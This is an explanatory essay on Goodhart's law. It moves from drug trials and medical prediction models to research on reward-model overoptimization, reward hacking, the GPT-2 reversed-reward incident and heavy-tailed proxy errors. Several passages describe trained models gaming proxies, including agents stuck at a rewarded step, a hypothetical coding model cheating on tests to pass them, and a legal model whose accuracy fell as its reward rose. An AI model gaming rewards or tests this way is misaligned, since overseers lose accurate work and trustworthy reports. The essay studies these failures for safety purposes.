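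Comparing patients who responded to the drugs with those who didn't would also have misled doctors. In CAST, people whose extra heartbeats were easy to suppress had about a 40% lower risk of dying from an abnormal rhythm than those whose extra heartbeats were hard to suppress. A doctor who saw the first group live longer could easily have credited the drug, even though those patients had been at lower risk all along.

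Trials that stop early because of a striking result tend to overstate it. Pratt and Moye also point out that the placebo group had unusually few deaths from abnormal rhythms, which would make the drugs look worse. But in the preliminary report, total mortality on the drugs was 2.5 times the placebo rate (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A follow-up trial of a third drug, moricizine, also stopped early because of excess deaths. Beta blockers, by contrast, improved survival after heart attacks, apparently without suppressing the extra beats, as Maloney notes.

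The number of people the drugs killed outside the trial is less clear. The book *Deadly Medicine* compared the toll to that of a war. *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997) tested this against national death rates from coronary disease, which fell steadily from 1982 to 1991, with no bump while the drugs were popular. The paper ruled out 6,000 to 25,000 additional deaths a year, but a smaller toll could go unnoticed in such large national totals. CAST tested only people who had had a heart attack and whose extra beats caused few or no symptoms. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors later applied the trial's findings too widely, to heart conditions it had not studied.

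### Predictions that confuse care with health

A hospital can make a similar mistake when it acts on a model's predictions. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that asthma lowered the risk. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015 that the pattern was real, because asthmatic patients usually went straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved many of them.

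Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% die without it, while 10% of other patients die. The model correctly predicts a 5% death rate for asthmatic patients because the hospital currently gives them intensive care. If the hospital then sends home the patients the model rates as lowest-risk, the asthmatic patients lose that care and their death rate rises to at least 20%.

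The researchers noticed the asthma rule before it harmed any patients. They also decided against using their most accurate model, a neural network, because it might have learned similar mistakes that they couldn't see. Caruana and colleagues later built models that show the effect of each feature separately, so that doctors can find and correct such rules. Doctors may still miss a mistaken rule if it fits what they already believe, as a rule that suppressing extra heartbeats lowered the risk of death would have in 1988.

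A model trained on medical records can go wrong because the records show only diagnosed illnesses. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe a 2017 study by Mullainathan and Obermeyer of what predicts a stroke. Some of the best predictors were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which is a plausible cause of strokes. The model had largely learned to pick out people who use a lot of health care, and who are therefore more likely to have a stroke diagnosed.

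In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American health systems were already using to select patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted costs as a proxy for medical need. They found that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. For example, two patients may be equally ill, but one has predicted costs of $8,000 and the other $5,000 because she has trouble getting appointments. A programme that admits anyone with predicted costs above $7,000 would accept the first and reject the second.

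The algorithm could predict costs accurately and still select the wrong people. Working with its developer, Obermeyer and colleagues found that predicting a combination of illness and cost, rather than cost alone, removed most of the disparity. Their study is strong evidence that cost and need had diverged. To establish that the algorithm worked against its goal, they would also have had to show that health systems would have chosen patients better without it.

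Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics, combining them with first-hand accounts, and involving the people a system affects. Patients who struggled to get appointments could have explained why low spending didn't mean good health. This advice would have helped less with the heart drugs, because neither patients nor doctors could tell which deaths the drugs had caused.

### Rewarding a step as if it were the goal

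Suppressing extra heartbeats didn't lead to longer lives. In other cases the rewarded step does lead to the goal, but only if the agent then goes on to pursue the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how training a reward model on human choices can cause an agent to stop at the step. In its opening example, a woman chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If health is her reason, an assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but one that assumes she enjoys vegetables will keep serving them.

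Their simplest mathematical example has three states, which could describe a program that sells houses. The program scores 0 for each day it waits for a buyer, −1 for each day of paperwork and 100 for the day it completes a sale, after which it goes back to waiting. Each day it waits, it has a 1% chance of finding a buyer. Once it finds one, it can complete the sale the next day or continue the paperwork indefinitely.

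The best policy is to find a buyer, do one day of paperwork and sell. This takes an average of 102 days (100 + 1 + 1) and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 a day. The worst policy is to do paperwork forever, which earns −1 point a day.

The value of a state includes both the reward the program gets there and the rewards it can expect later. Paperwork is unpleasant but has a high value because a sale is one day away. The table sets the value of waiting at zero and shows a proxy made up of 97% true reward and 3% value.

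| State | True reward | Value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paperwork | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Sale | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

Under this proxy, endless paperwork earns 1.9 points a day. Selling houses earns 1.9 + 100 points every 102 days, or about 1.0 a day. Training on the proxy therefore favours endless paperwork, the worst possible policy by the true reward. A program that chose at random whether to move on or stay put would average about 0.5 points a day, so the owner would have been better off without the training.

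The proxy's error is small, but it does great damage because sales are rare, while the program can do paperwork every day. If the program had a 10% chance of finding a buyer each day, the same 3% mixture would do no harm, since selling would earn about 8.4 points a day under the proxy and paperwork would earn only 1.5.

Developers can confuse reward with value when they learn a reward from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. The usual method assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip, but people also care about where a clip ends. For example, they would probably prefer a clip that ends with a buyer and paperwork to one that ends with more waiting, even though the paperwork itself has a negative reward.

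Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward equals the value plus a constant if people judge this way, each comparison is between two single moves from the same state, and there is enough data linking all the states. In the house-selling example, a program trained on that reward would get stuck whenever a sale was worth more than about 1.01 points. Comparisons of longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value instead.

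The theorems about getting stuck cover only this three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general result to future work. They point to a similar failure in experiments on Atari games by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In the standard treatment, a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the learned reward credits each short success, the AI could earn more reward by repeating one-minute exercises forever than by curing the patient, because a cured patient would leave.

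Potential-based shaping, the remedy for reward loops, would also work in the house-selling example. If the developer added the change in value to the true reward, the program would gain 97.1 points for finding a buyer but nothing more for staying at the paperwork. The developer would have to separate how much people like a state from what they expect it to lead to, and Marklund and colleagues think this may be too difficult to do perfectly.

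### A reward with its sign reversed

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of text in ways people liked. They scored its continuations with a reward model trained on human raters' choices, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, which helps to keep the text fluent. The intended score was

r − βD,

where r is the reward model's rating, D is the distance from the original model and β sets the size of the penalty. During one overnight run, an error in the code reversed the sign of the reward.

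Reversing the whole formula gives −r + βD, which rewards a model for moving away from ordinary language and would probably have produced gibberish. But the same error also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model was in effect training on −r − βD. Some invented values, with β set to 1, show the difference.

| Output | r | D | Intended score, r − D | Whole formula reversed, −r + D | Actual score, −r − D |
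|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant story | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Offensive story | −4 | 2 | −6 | 6 | 2 |
| Gibberish | −3 | 30 | −33 | 33 | −27 |

The intended formula gives the pleasant story the highest score, and reversing the whole formula gives gibberish the highest score. With the actual error, the highest score goes to fluent text that people rate as badly as possible. The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that.

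The raters followed their instructions and kept giving the explicit text low ratings, but the reversed sign turned those ratings into rewards. More careful rating would only have trained the model more precisely toward what people disliked. The raters could not stop the run, and the researchers, who could have, were asleep until it finished. The researchers later suggested giving raters something like the cord that lets any worker at a Toyota factory halt the production line.

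The trained model was far worse than the original GPT-2 by the researchers' own standard, so this is a clear case of inversion. The damage was also easy to undo, because they could correct the code and start again from the original model. An automatic check could have caught the error sooner by halting the run once the average human rating fell well below the original model's. Such a check works only when the ratings are sound. In CAST, a check based on extra heartbeats would have indicated success while patients were dying.

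## How hard a proxy can be pursued before the goal suffers

OpenAI's reversed reward would have been harmful at any strength. Many other proxies help up to a point, so an overseer needs to know how far to go. In the invented school, a bonus of $3.75 an hour did the most for pupils' education, and only a bonus above $7.50 left them worse off than no bonus. Optimisation pressure is how strongly an incentive pushes behaviour towards higher values of the proxy. A bigger bonus, a longer training run or stricter selection increases it.

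### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal.

| Effect | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for luck | The top scorer in a hiring test is usually less able than the score suggests |
| Extremal | The link holds for ordinary values but not for extreme ones | A wind gauge reads too low in storms beyond its design limit |
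| Causal | The overseer's own action changes the link | Windmills crowded onto a windy site slow the wind |
| Adversarial | Agents with goals of their own exploit the proxy | People breed cobras for the bounty, as in the doubtful story |

Every imperfect measure has a regressional effect, but that effect alone does limited damage. Suppose ability and luck both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and ability has four times the variance of luck. An applicant's ability is then, on average, 4/(4 + 1) or 80% as far above the mean as the score is. Someone who scores 10 points above the mean is about 8 points above it in ability, and someone 20 points above in score is about 16 above in ability. The shortfall doubles from 2 points to 4, but the employer still does best to hire the top scorer, so if a goal starts to fall as pressure rises, the fall must have another cause.

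### Proxies that could go wrong

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether any proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but is worth less (1 against 2). If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less, even though the proxy omits the kitchen.

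The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only on half of all days, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true goal. A robot that cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true goal, so the proxy ranks it below the first robot even though it is better.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This holds even among policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy. But if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy that neither gives every policy the same score nor exactly copies the true ranking.

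The theorem doesn't establish how likely the harm is. A proxy is hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never reach them. The definition also compares the two policies with each other, not with the baseline. A policy that solved climate change would score badly on dishes and well on human welfare, but Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover it. Their claim that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized" is stronger than the theorem supports, and they acknowledge that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. To find out how hard a proxy can be optimized before the goal suffers, researchers have to look at what happens as optimization proceeds.

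### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-n sampling optimizes for a proxy without further training. The model writes n answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. A larger n means stronger optimization for the reward model's score.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a proxy that looks sound until someone optimises it. A model gives each of two reasonable answers 49% of the time and a third answer 2% of the time. The reward gives 60% of its weight to true quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature. Suppose, for illustration, that the answers have qualities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 and that only the third has the irrelevant feature. Their rewards are then 0.48, 0.36 and 0.52, so the worst answer has the highest reward.

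With no selection, average quality is 0.69. Picking the answer with the highest reward out of four raises it to 0.74, because the third answer seldom turns up and the reward ranks the two common ones correctly. With ten answers, average quality is back to 0.69. With a hundred, the third answer turns up 87% of the time and always has the highest reward when it does, so average quality falls to 0.28. A developer who checked the reward on ordinary answers would have found that it went up with quality.

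### The rise and fall of the true score

To compare amounts of pressure, researchers often measure how far a policy has moved from its starting policy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If Q(x) is the probability of output x under the starting policy and P(x) its probability under the new one, then

KL = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)],

where the sum covers every possible output. It is zero if nothing has changed. If a model apologised in 10% of its answers and now does so in 50%, with no other change, the KL divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly. It is about 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand.

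Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this measure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), whose experiment became the standard one. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score, with the starting policy's average set to zero.

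Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are positive constants that depend on the proxy model's size and training data. The slope of this curve is α − 2βd, so the score peaks where the slope is zero, at d = α/2β. It returns to its starting level when the bracket is zero, at d = α/β, twice as far out. The value of education in the school example follows the same kind of curve, which is why $7.50 is exactly double $3.75.

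If α = 1, β = 0.25 and the proxy score rises by one point for each unit of d, the gap between the two scores is 0.25d².

| Answers to choose from | KL | d | Proxy score | True score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Baseline |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | Divergence |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | Divergence, at the peak |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | Divergence |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 | Divergence, back at the start |
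| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 5 | −1.25 | Inversion |

The proxy and the goal diverge as soon as selection begins, but the result becomes worse than a single answer only when the proxy chooses from more than 24 million answers. Choosing from 22,000 would waste a great deal of computing but still give a better result than a single answer.

Reinforcement learning gave a different curve, d(α − β ln d), which peaks later and falls more gently. The curve returns to its starting value when d is e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that this curve also fits methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model.

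Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it held for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data gave higher gold scores and less decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, the proxy was hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller policy's.

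In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the decline mainly to the extremal effect. If longer answers were always better in the data the proxy learned from, for example, the proxy would give very long answers the highest scores, even where extra length no longer helped. They thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

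### Whether the score fell below its start

Gao and colleagues report in their text that gold scores rose and then fell, but not that any average ended below the starting policy's. Their formulas predict a score below that level if d, the distance from the starting policy, is large enough. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that too much optimization pressure loses earlier gains, but only weak evidence that it leaves the result worse than at the start.

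The gold model is also a proxy for what people want. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the proxy model rated "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Its top choice out of a hundred described a tornado and got a gold score of −0.34. Its top choice out of 30,000 described a pothole and got 0.55, higher than the correct answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not capture any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want.

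Training on a proxy can leave a model worse at the goal than it was before. A more recent paper, *Better Call Reward* (2026), measured such a decline in a legal reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning on a proxy reward. On the same 320 held-out examples, the share the model got right was 43 percentage points lower after training than before. It went from right to wrong on 141 examples and from wrong to right on only 4, so chance can't explain the drop. Meanwhile, its answers looked more professional, with more citations and more legal jargon, and were 86 words longer on average.

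This is an inversion, as was the collapse of Cheng and colleagues' mathematics model. The decline also started early. On a separate set of 84 examples, accuracy was 50% after 15 of the 476 training steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, while the proxy reward rose over the same steps.

Some failures are reported without a test from before the training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy apologised more and more until training collapsed.

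*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports a 2025 analysis in which Khalaf and colleagues found that optimising an imperfect proxy harder can make the true score rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the outset, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. A reward model that overrates every answer by exactly 5 points still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing by its scores does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors are largest for the behaviour that optimisation favours.

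### Running into a boundary

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the rise and fall with geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They represent each policy as a point in a space with many dimensions. Each coordinate is how often the policy takes a particular action in a particular situation, with later actions counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy scores higher the farther its point lies in that direction.

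A hypothetical walk across a field shows how this works in two dimensions. The goal is to get as far north as possible, but the walker is rewarded for distance covered on a bearing 60° east of north. After 100 metres on that bearing, the walker is 50 metres further north and reaches a fence running from northwest to southeast. The walker can now earn more only by following the fence southeast. Each metre along it gains about 0.26 metres on the rewarded bearing but loses about 0.71 metres of northward progress. After about 71 metres along the fence, the walker is no further north than at the start. If the fence continues, the walker can keep earning rewards while ending up south of the starting point.

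The reward is the same one that was useful until the walker met the fence. Had the rewarded bearing been 40° east of north, following the fence northwest would have brought more reward, and the walker would have continued to gain. A smaller angle between proxy and goal therefore makes a decline less likely. Greater optimisation pressure raises the chance of a decline because the optimiser meets more boundaries, and each turn takes it further from the direction of the proxy.

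The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the overseer doesn't know the true direction but is confident that it lies within an angle θ of the proxy. If a step is at an angle φ to the proxy, each metre gains cos φ on the proxy. In the worst case, the true direction is another θ away from the step, and the step does harm if φ + θ exceeds 90°. That is the same as

cos φ < sin θ.

The overseer should therefore stop the walk as soon as the proxy gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the gain from moving straight in the proxy's direction. With θ at 60°, sin θ is 0.87. The walker gains 1 per metre in the open field and 0.26 along the fence, so the overseer should stop the walk at the fence.

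The rule also stops the walk there when the angle is 40°. The gain along the fence is then 0.09, well below the limit of 0.64, but continuing would have taken the walker further north. Because the rule protects against losing ground on any goal the overseer considers possible, it gives up progress towards most of them.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and random mazes of states, with randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards. Without the rule, the true reward dropped from its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. Some of these drops left it above its starting level, so 19.3% isn't the rate of inversion. The rule prevented the drop every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the overseer is overconfident and sets θ too small, the guarantee no longer holds. For a large system,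 the developer would also have to estimate the policy's position from samples of its behaviour, which can take a lot of resources and give noisy results.

### Rare but very large errors

The damage from pursuing a proxy harder also depends on how often the proxy has extreme errors. Statisticians call the extreme ends of a distribution its tails. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, extreme values are so rare that they hardly matter. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of wealth, a few enormous values can outweigh all the others combined.

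Suppose a model's answers have true qualities spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a reward model scores them with errors of no more than about a point. The highest-scoring of 10,000 answers will then be very good. Now suppose the reward model also mistakenly adds a bonus of 100 to 1,000 points to one answer in a thousand, regardless of quality. About ten of the 10,000 answers will get a bonus, and the one with the largest bonus will almost always score highest. Its quality will average about 5, the same as for an answer picked at random. If only answers of quality 1 get the bonus, the highest-scoring answer will have quality 1, and the developer would have done better to pick at random.

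El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove results about a measure M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the error. When G and ξ are independent and normal, stricter selection makes M less informative among the top candidates, but only very slowly. When G is bounded and ξ has a heavy, power-law tail, stricter selection first raises the average G, then lowers it sharply, and finally returns it to its level without selection. They call this the strong form of Goodhart's law because further optimising M lowers G.

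The strong form falls short of inversion. If the error is independent of the goal, a better candidate is at least as likely as a worse one to pass any threshold. Selection on M can therefore lose all its gains, but it can't push the average below that of a random pick. Inversion requires errors that favour bad candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where worse candidates have heavier-tailed errors, and the average goal value falls without limit as the threshold rises.

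They also offer a rough guide to how selective an overseer can safely be when tails are heavy. If M and G have a correlation of 0.99, the overseer should not select more narrowly than the top 14%. Safely picking the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995, which few institutions' measures reach.

In a simple simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang used a proxy for user satisfaction to choose among 100,000 versions of a system that recommends content. The proxy underestimated how far users' tastes would drift towards what they had already seen. Its correlation with true satisfaction was 0.8, yet the version it ranked first scored 986 on true satisfaction, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

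Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. They find that when both are normally distributed and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising with the measure, even if the goal and the error are correlated. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors go with low values of the goal. In this case, the goal averages 1 without selection and falls towards its minimum of 0 as selection gets stricter. Oddly, a lighter tail makes it fall faster. Heavy tails are a warning sign, but the amount of harm depends on which candidates get the large errors.

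### When staying close is not enough

Developers usually penalise a policy's KL divergence from its starting point during training, hoping that a policy that stays close will remain about as good. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail when errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed.

Suppose a policy gives a certain meaningless answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at a million points. If the policy starts giving that answer once in a thousand times, its average reward rises by about 1,000 points. The KL divergence is only about 0.006, because the policy otherwise behaves as before, so a KL penalty would barely discourage the change even though the answers are no better. But Kwa and colleagues show that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty can raise true quality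 indefinitely, provided quality has no upper limit.

They use "catastrophe" to mean a return to the baseline, not a fall below it. They add that training may not find such a policy, since many others also do well. In two openly available reward models they examined, the scores appeared light-tailed, though one result on random text was ambiguous. When they searched for word sequences with unusually high scores, the gains were too small and the sequences too improbable to exploit easily. However, they think that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality and that future rewards may have heavier tails.

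The legal model's accuracy was already falling by the 45th step, when its logged KL divergence was only 0.007. If that figure is an average per token (a word or part of a word), as is common in such logs, the divergence over a whole answer was much larger. Either way, a low logged KL did not rule out a fall in accuracy. Gao and colleagues likewise caution that small but well-aimed changes can alter behaviour substantially at a low KL.

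### Limits an overseer can set

An overseer who can measure the goal occasionally should use those measurements to decide when to stop. A developer might hold back a few hundred questions with trusted answers and test each saved version of the model on them. In the legal case, such a test would have revealed the decline within the first tenth of the training. The developer can then return to the best version, which may come well before the last one but still be better than the original. If the developer trusts only a bound on the proxy's error, they can use Karwowski and colleagues' rule instead, though this gives up some reward. Applying no pressure, as an employer does by paying a flat wage, makes sense only if even the best version is no better than the original.

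Staying near known behaviour is most useful when the proxy's errors are small there and light-tailed further out. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner but didn't improve it at any given distance from the starting model, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe they describe. A developer can bound the reward by capping very high scores.

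The developer can also shift the range of answers on which the proxy is reliable by collecting new human judgements of the model's current answers. If a run covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final score is βd ln k higher than with a single stage. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 4, the score from reinforcement learning is 2.6 with one stage and 4 with four. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first, and Wang and colleagues report that the gains shrink with each round. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead corrects the reward model for the policy's current answers without collecting new data, and reaches a higher final reward than the standard method.

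A more ambitious approach, called inverse reward design, is to have the agent treat the stated reward as evidence about the goal rather than as the goal itself. The agent infers which goals would have led a sensible designer to write this reward for the situations the designer had in mind.

Suppose a designer tests a robot mower in gardens with only grass and paving, then rewards it with one point for each square metre of grass it cuts. The robot then works in a garden with a flower bed. The reward doesn't penalise driving over the flowers, but the designer would have written the same reward whether they wanted flowers protected, ignored or flattened, because the test gardens had none. The reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants done with grass, but tells us nothing about what they want done with flowers.

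The robot can be uncertain about the flowers and still trample them. If it assigns equal probability to crossing the bed being worth −10, 0 or +10 points, the average is zero, so it will take the short cut to save time. To protect the flowers, it has to give extra weight to the worst possibility, or ask. Karwowski and colleagues derive a cautious method of this sort, which picks the policy with the best worst-case score over all goals within an angle θ of the proxy reward. In effect, it subtracts a penalty, proportional to tan θ, for any part of the agent's behaviour at right angles to the proxy. If the overseer trusts the proxy completely, θ and the penalty are both zero. As trust declines, the penalty grows and the agent passes up more opportunities that would have turned out well.

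## Whether the historical cases are evidence about trained systems

Discussions of AI often borrow their warnings from institutions. Manheim and Garrabrant, for instance, illustrate one of their four effects with the cobra bounty. The borrowing relies on an argument that people seldom write out in full:

1. Overseers who know too little about the work they reward often choose proxies that leave the goal worse served than no reward would have.
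2. The cause doesn't depend on anything peculiar to people.
3. Training a model on a score involves the same cause, often with more pressure.

Anyone who accepts all three claims should expect inversion in trained systems, including untested ones. How strongly they should expect it depends mostly on how frequent "often" is, and famous cases are a poor measure of that frequency.

### Why famous failures can't give a rate

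Suppose governments and companies set up 1,000 proxies and 50 of them invert. Writers retell 80% of the inversions, because they make good stories, but only 1% of the other cases. About 81% of the cases that readers hear about will be inversions. If 500 of the proxies had inverted, the figure would be 99%. Readers would struggle to tell from these cases whether 5% or 50% of proxies invert.

Poorly supported stories also persist because people retell them. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, list two dozen examples of failing proxies from government, business, science, AI and biology. Their list includes the cobra bounty, though the Friends of Snakes Society found no record from the time of anyone breeding cobras for it. They also retell a story, which they label apocryphal, about a Soviet factory that made millions of flimsy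 nails when the state rewarded it for the number of nails and a single immense nail when rewarded for weight. They write that Hanoi's rat population surged after its bounty ended because people set their now worthless rats free, but the surviving tallies can't confirm a surge.

Cases where someone could estimate the baseline are more informative, and their results are mixed. Randomized experiments showed that the fine in Haifa increased lateness and that the heart drugs killed patients. Publishing surgeons' death rates seems to have harmed patients in New York and Pennsylvania, at least in the short run. But the credits for destroying HFC-23 probably had little net effect on emissions, there is little sign that Medicare's readmission penalty harmed heart attack patients, and late pick-ups fell in Asnières-sur-Seine when the city introduced its fine. These cases aren't a random sample either,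 because researchers tend to study incentives they already suspect, so they show that inversion happens but not that it is the usual result.

A survey of incentives now in use would have the opposite bias. John and colleagues point out that a company whose internal targets drift too far from profit may have to change them or go bankrupt. Economists have therefore tended to treat the survival of a practice, such as paying fixed wages, as evidence that it works. If bad incentives disappear faster than good ones, the survivors make proxies look safer than they are. AI developers filter their results similarly when they discard training runs that go badly and release the models that passed their tests. But researchers are more likely to write up a striking failure than a run in which nothing went wrong.

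### What a cheating rate measures

Researchers can count how often a trained model cheats, but that number isn't a rate of inversion. In an invented example, a developer rewards a model for passing the tests on programming tasks, then tries three trained versions on 100 new tasks.

| Model | Solved honestly | Cheated | Failed | Tests passed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 | Baseline |
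| Version A | 55 | 20 | 25 | 75 | Divergence |
| Version B | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90 | Divergence |
| Version C | 30 | 45 | 25 | 75 | Inversion |

Versions B and C cheat equally often, but B solves more tasks honestly than the original model and C solves fewer. Versions A and C pass the same number of tests. To tell divergence from inversion, the developer has to compare the number of tasks each version solves honestly with the number the original model solved.

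The answer also depends on how much harm a false pass does. If each one reduces the value to the developer by a fraction h of a solved task, version A is worth 55 − 20h solved tasks, which is less than the original 40 once h exceeds 0.75. For version B the threshold is only 0.11. If engineers have to track down every false pass, h could easily reach either figure.

A model can pass Jose and Stastny's altered tests only by cheating, which makes cheating easy to detect. But because honest work gets no reward on these tests, a model may cheat far more often than it would on ordinary tasks.

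The legal model, the mathematics model and OpenAI's reversed reward are clear inversions, but they are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often inversion happens. Karwowski and colleagues used randomly generated rewards, which are closer to an unselected sample, and fewer than a fifth of their experiments ended in inversion. But random rewards in small mazes are a poor guide to rewards that developers design with care.

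### A theory that covers brains and markets

John and colleagues set out to show that the failures on their list share one cause, which they call proxy failure. Their word for the overseer is "regulator", and it covers anything that pursues an apparent goal by rewarding or selecting agents, including a market, a population of peahens or the brain's dopamine system. They argue that pressure towards failure arises under two conditions:

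- **Feedback.** The regulator rewards agents for the proxy or selects them by it. Many writers they cite add that higher stakes bring more pressure.
- **Complexity.** Some actions raise the proxy without raising the goal, raise the goal without raising the proxy, or raise both by different amounts.

A school that rewards test marks meets both conditions, since drilling may raise marks with less effort than good teaching does. John and colleagues suspect that the more causal routes a system contains, the less likely the best action for the proxy is to be the best for the goal. They acknowledge that this still needs rigorous testing.

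John and colleagues use biological examples to argue that a proxy can come to work against its goal without anyone intending it. In 1920, a researcher observed 18 newborn opossums reach their mother's pouch and compete for 13 teats. Infants that don't get a teat die, so the race serves the mother as a test of health. Newborn marsupials have exceptionally strong forearms, and John and colleagues argue that a weak infant that put its growth into its arms would beat a healthier one that grew evenly, without any plan to deceive its mother. In the brain, addictive drugs set off the dopamine signal that normally helps to mark an action as valuable, so the brain overvalues the drug and the addict neglects other needs.

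This is reasonable support for the claim that a proxy can diverge from a goal without human cunning. It is much weaker support for inversion, because John and colleagues define proxy failure as divergence and say that it need not be complete. Without the race, chance would decide which 13 opossums survived. The race is worse for the mother than chance only if the winners are less healthy than the litter as a whole, and John and colleagues give no evidence that they are. Similarly, a dopamine system that drugs can exploit is probably far better than none, because an animal with no signal of value could not rank eating above sitting still.

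John and colleagues also describe forces that limit the damage. The proxy may be so closely tied to the goal that agents can't fake it. Agents may inflate a proxy without making it less informative, as when every teacher adds ten marks and the ranking of pupils stays the same. Competition may discipline the regulator, as the threat of bankruptcy disciplines a company. The two conditions therefore predict a tendency, and the strength of these forces determines how far it goes.

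### Disputes about whose goal counts

In one of the 20 commentaries the journal printed on John and colleagues' article, the evolutionary biologist Peter Nonacs denies that two of the biological examples are failures. If a peahen's goal is to have as many grandchildren as possible, he argues, a mate with a huge tail serves it well, because her sons will inherit the tail and attract mates even if it endangers them. An infant marsupial that wins a teat but dies before breeding gains nothing in evolutionary terms. Natural selection should therefore balance the strong arms that help it win a teat against its general health, and the same balance suits the mother.

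John and colleagues reply that failure is always relative to a choice of regulator, goal and agent, and that no choice is the correct one. They imagine a neighbouring population of peafowl in which long tails never spread. It would waste less energy on display and be fitter on average. Tuomas Pernu, another commentator, makes the related point that in addiction the person may be failing while the dopamine system works as it should.

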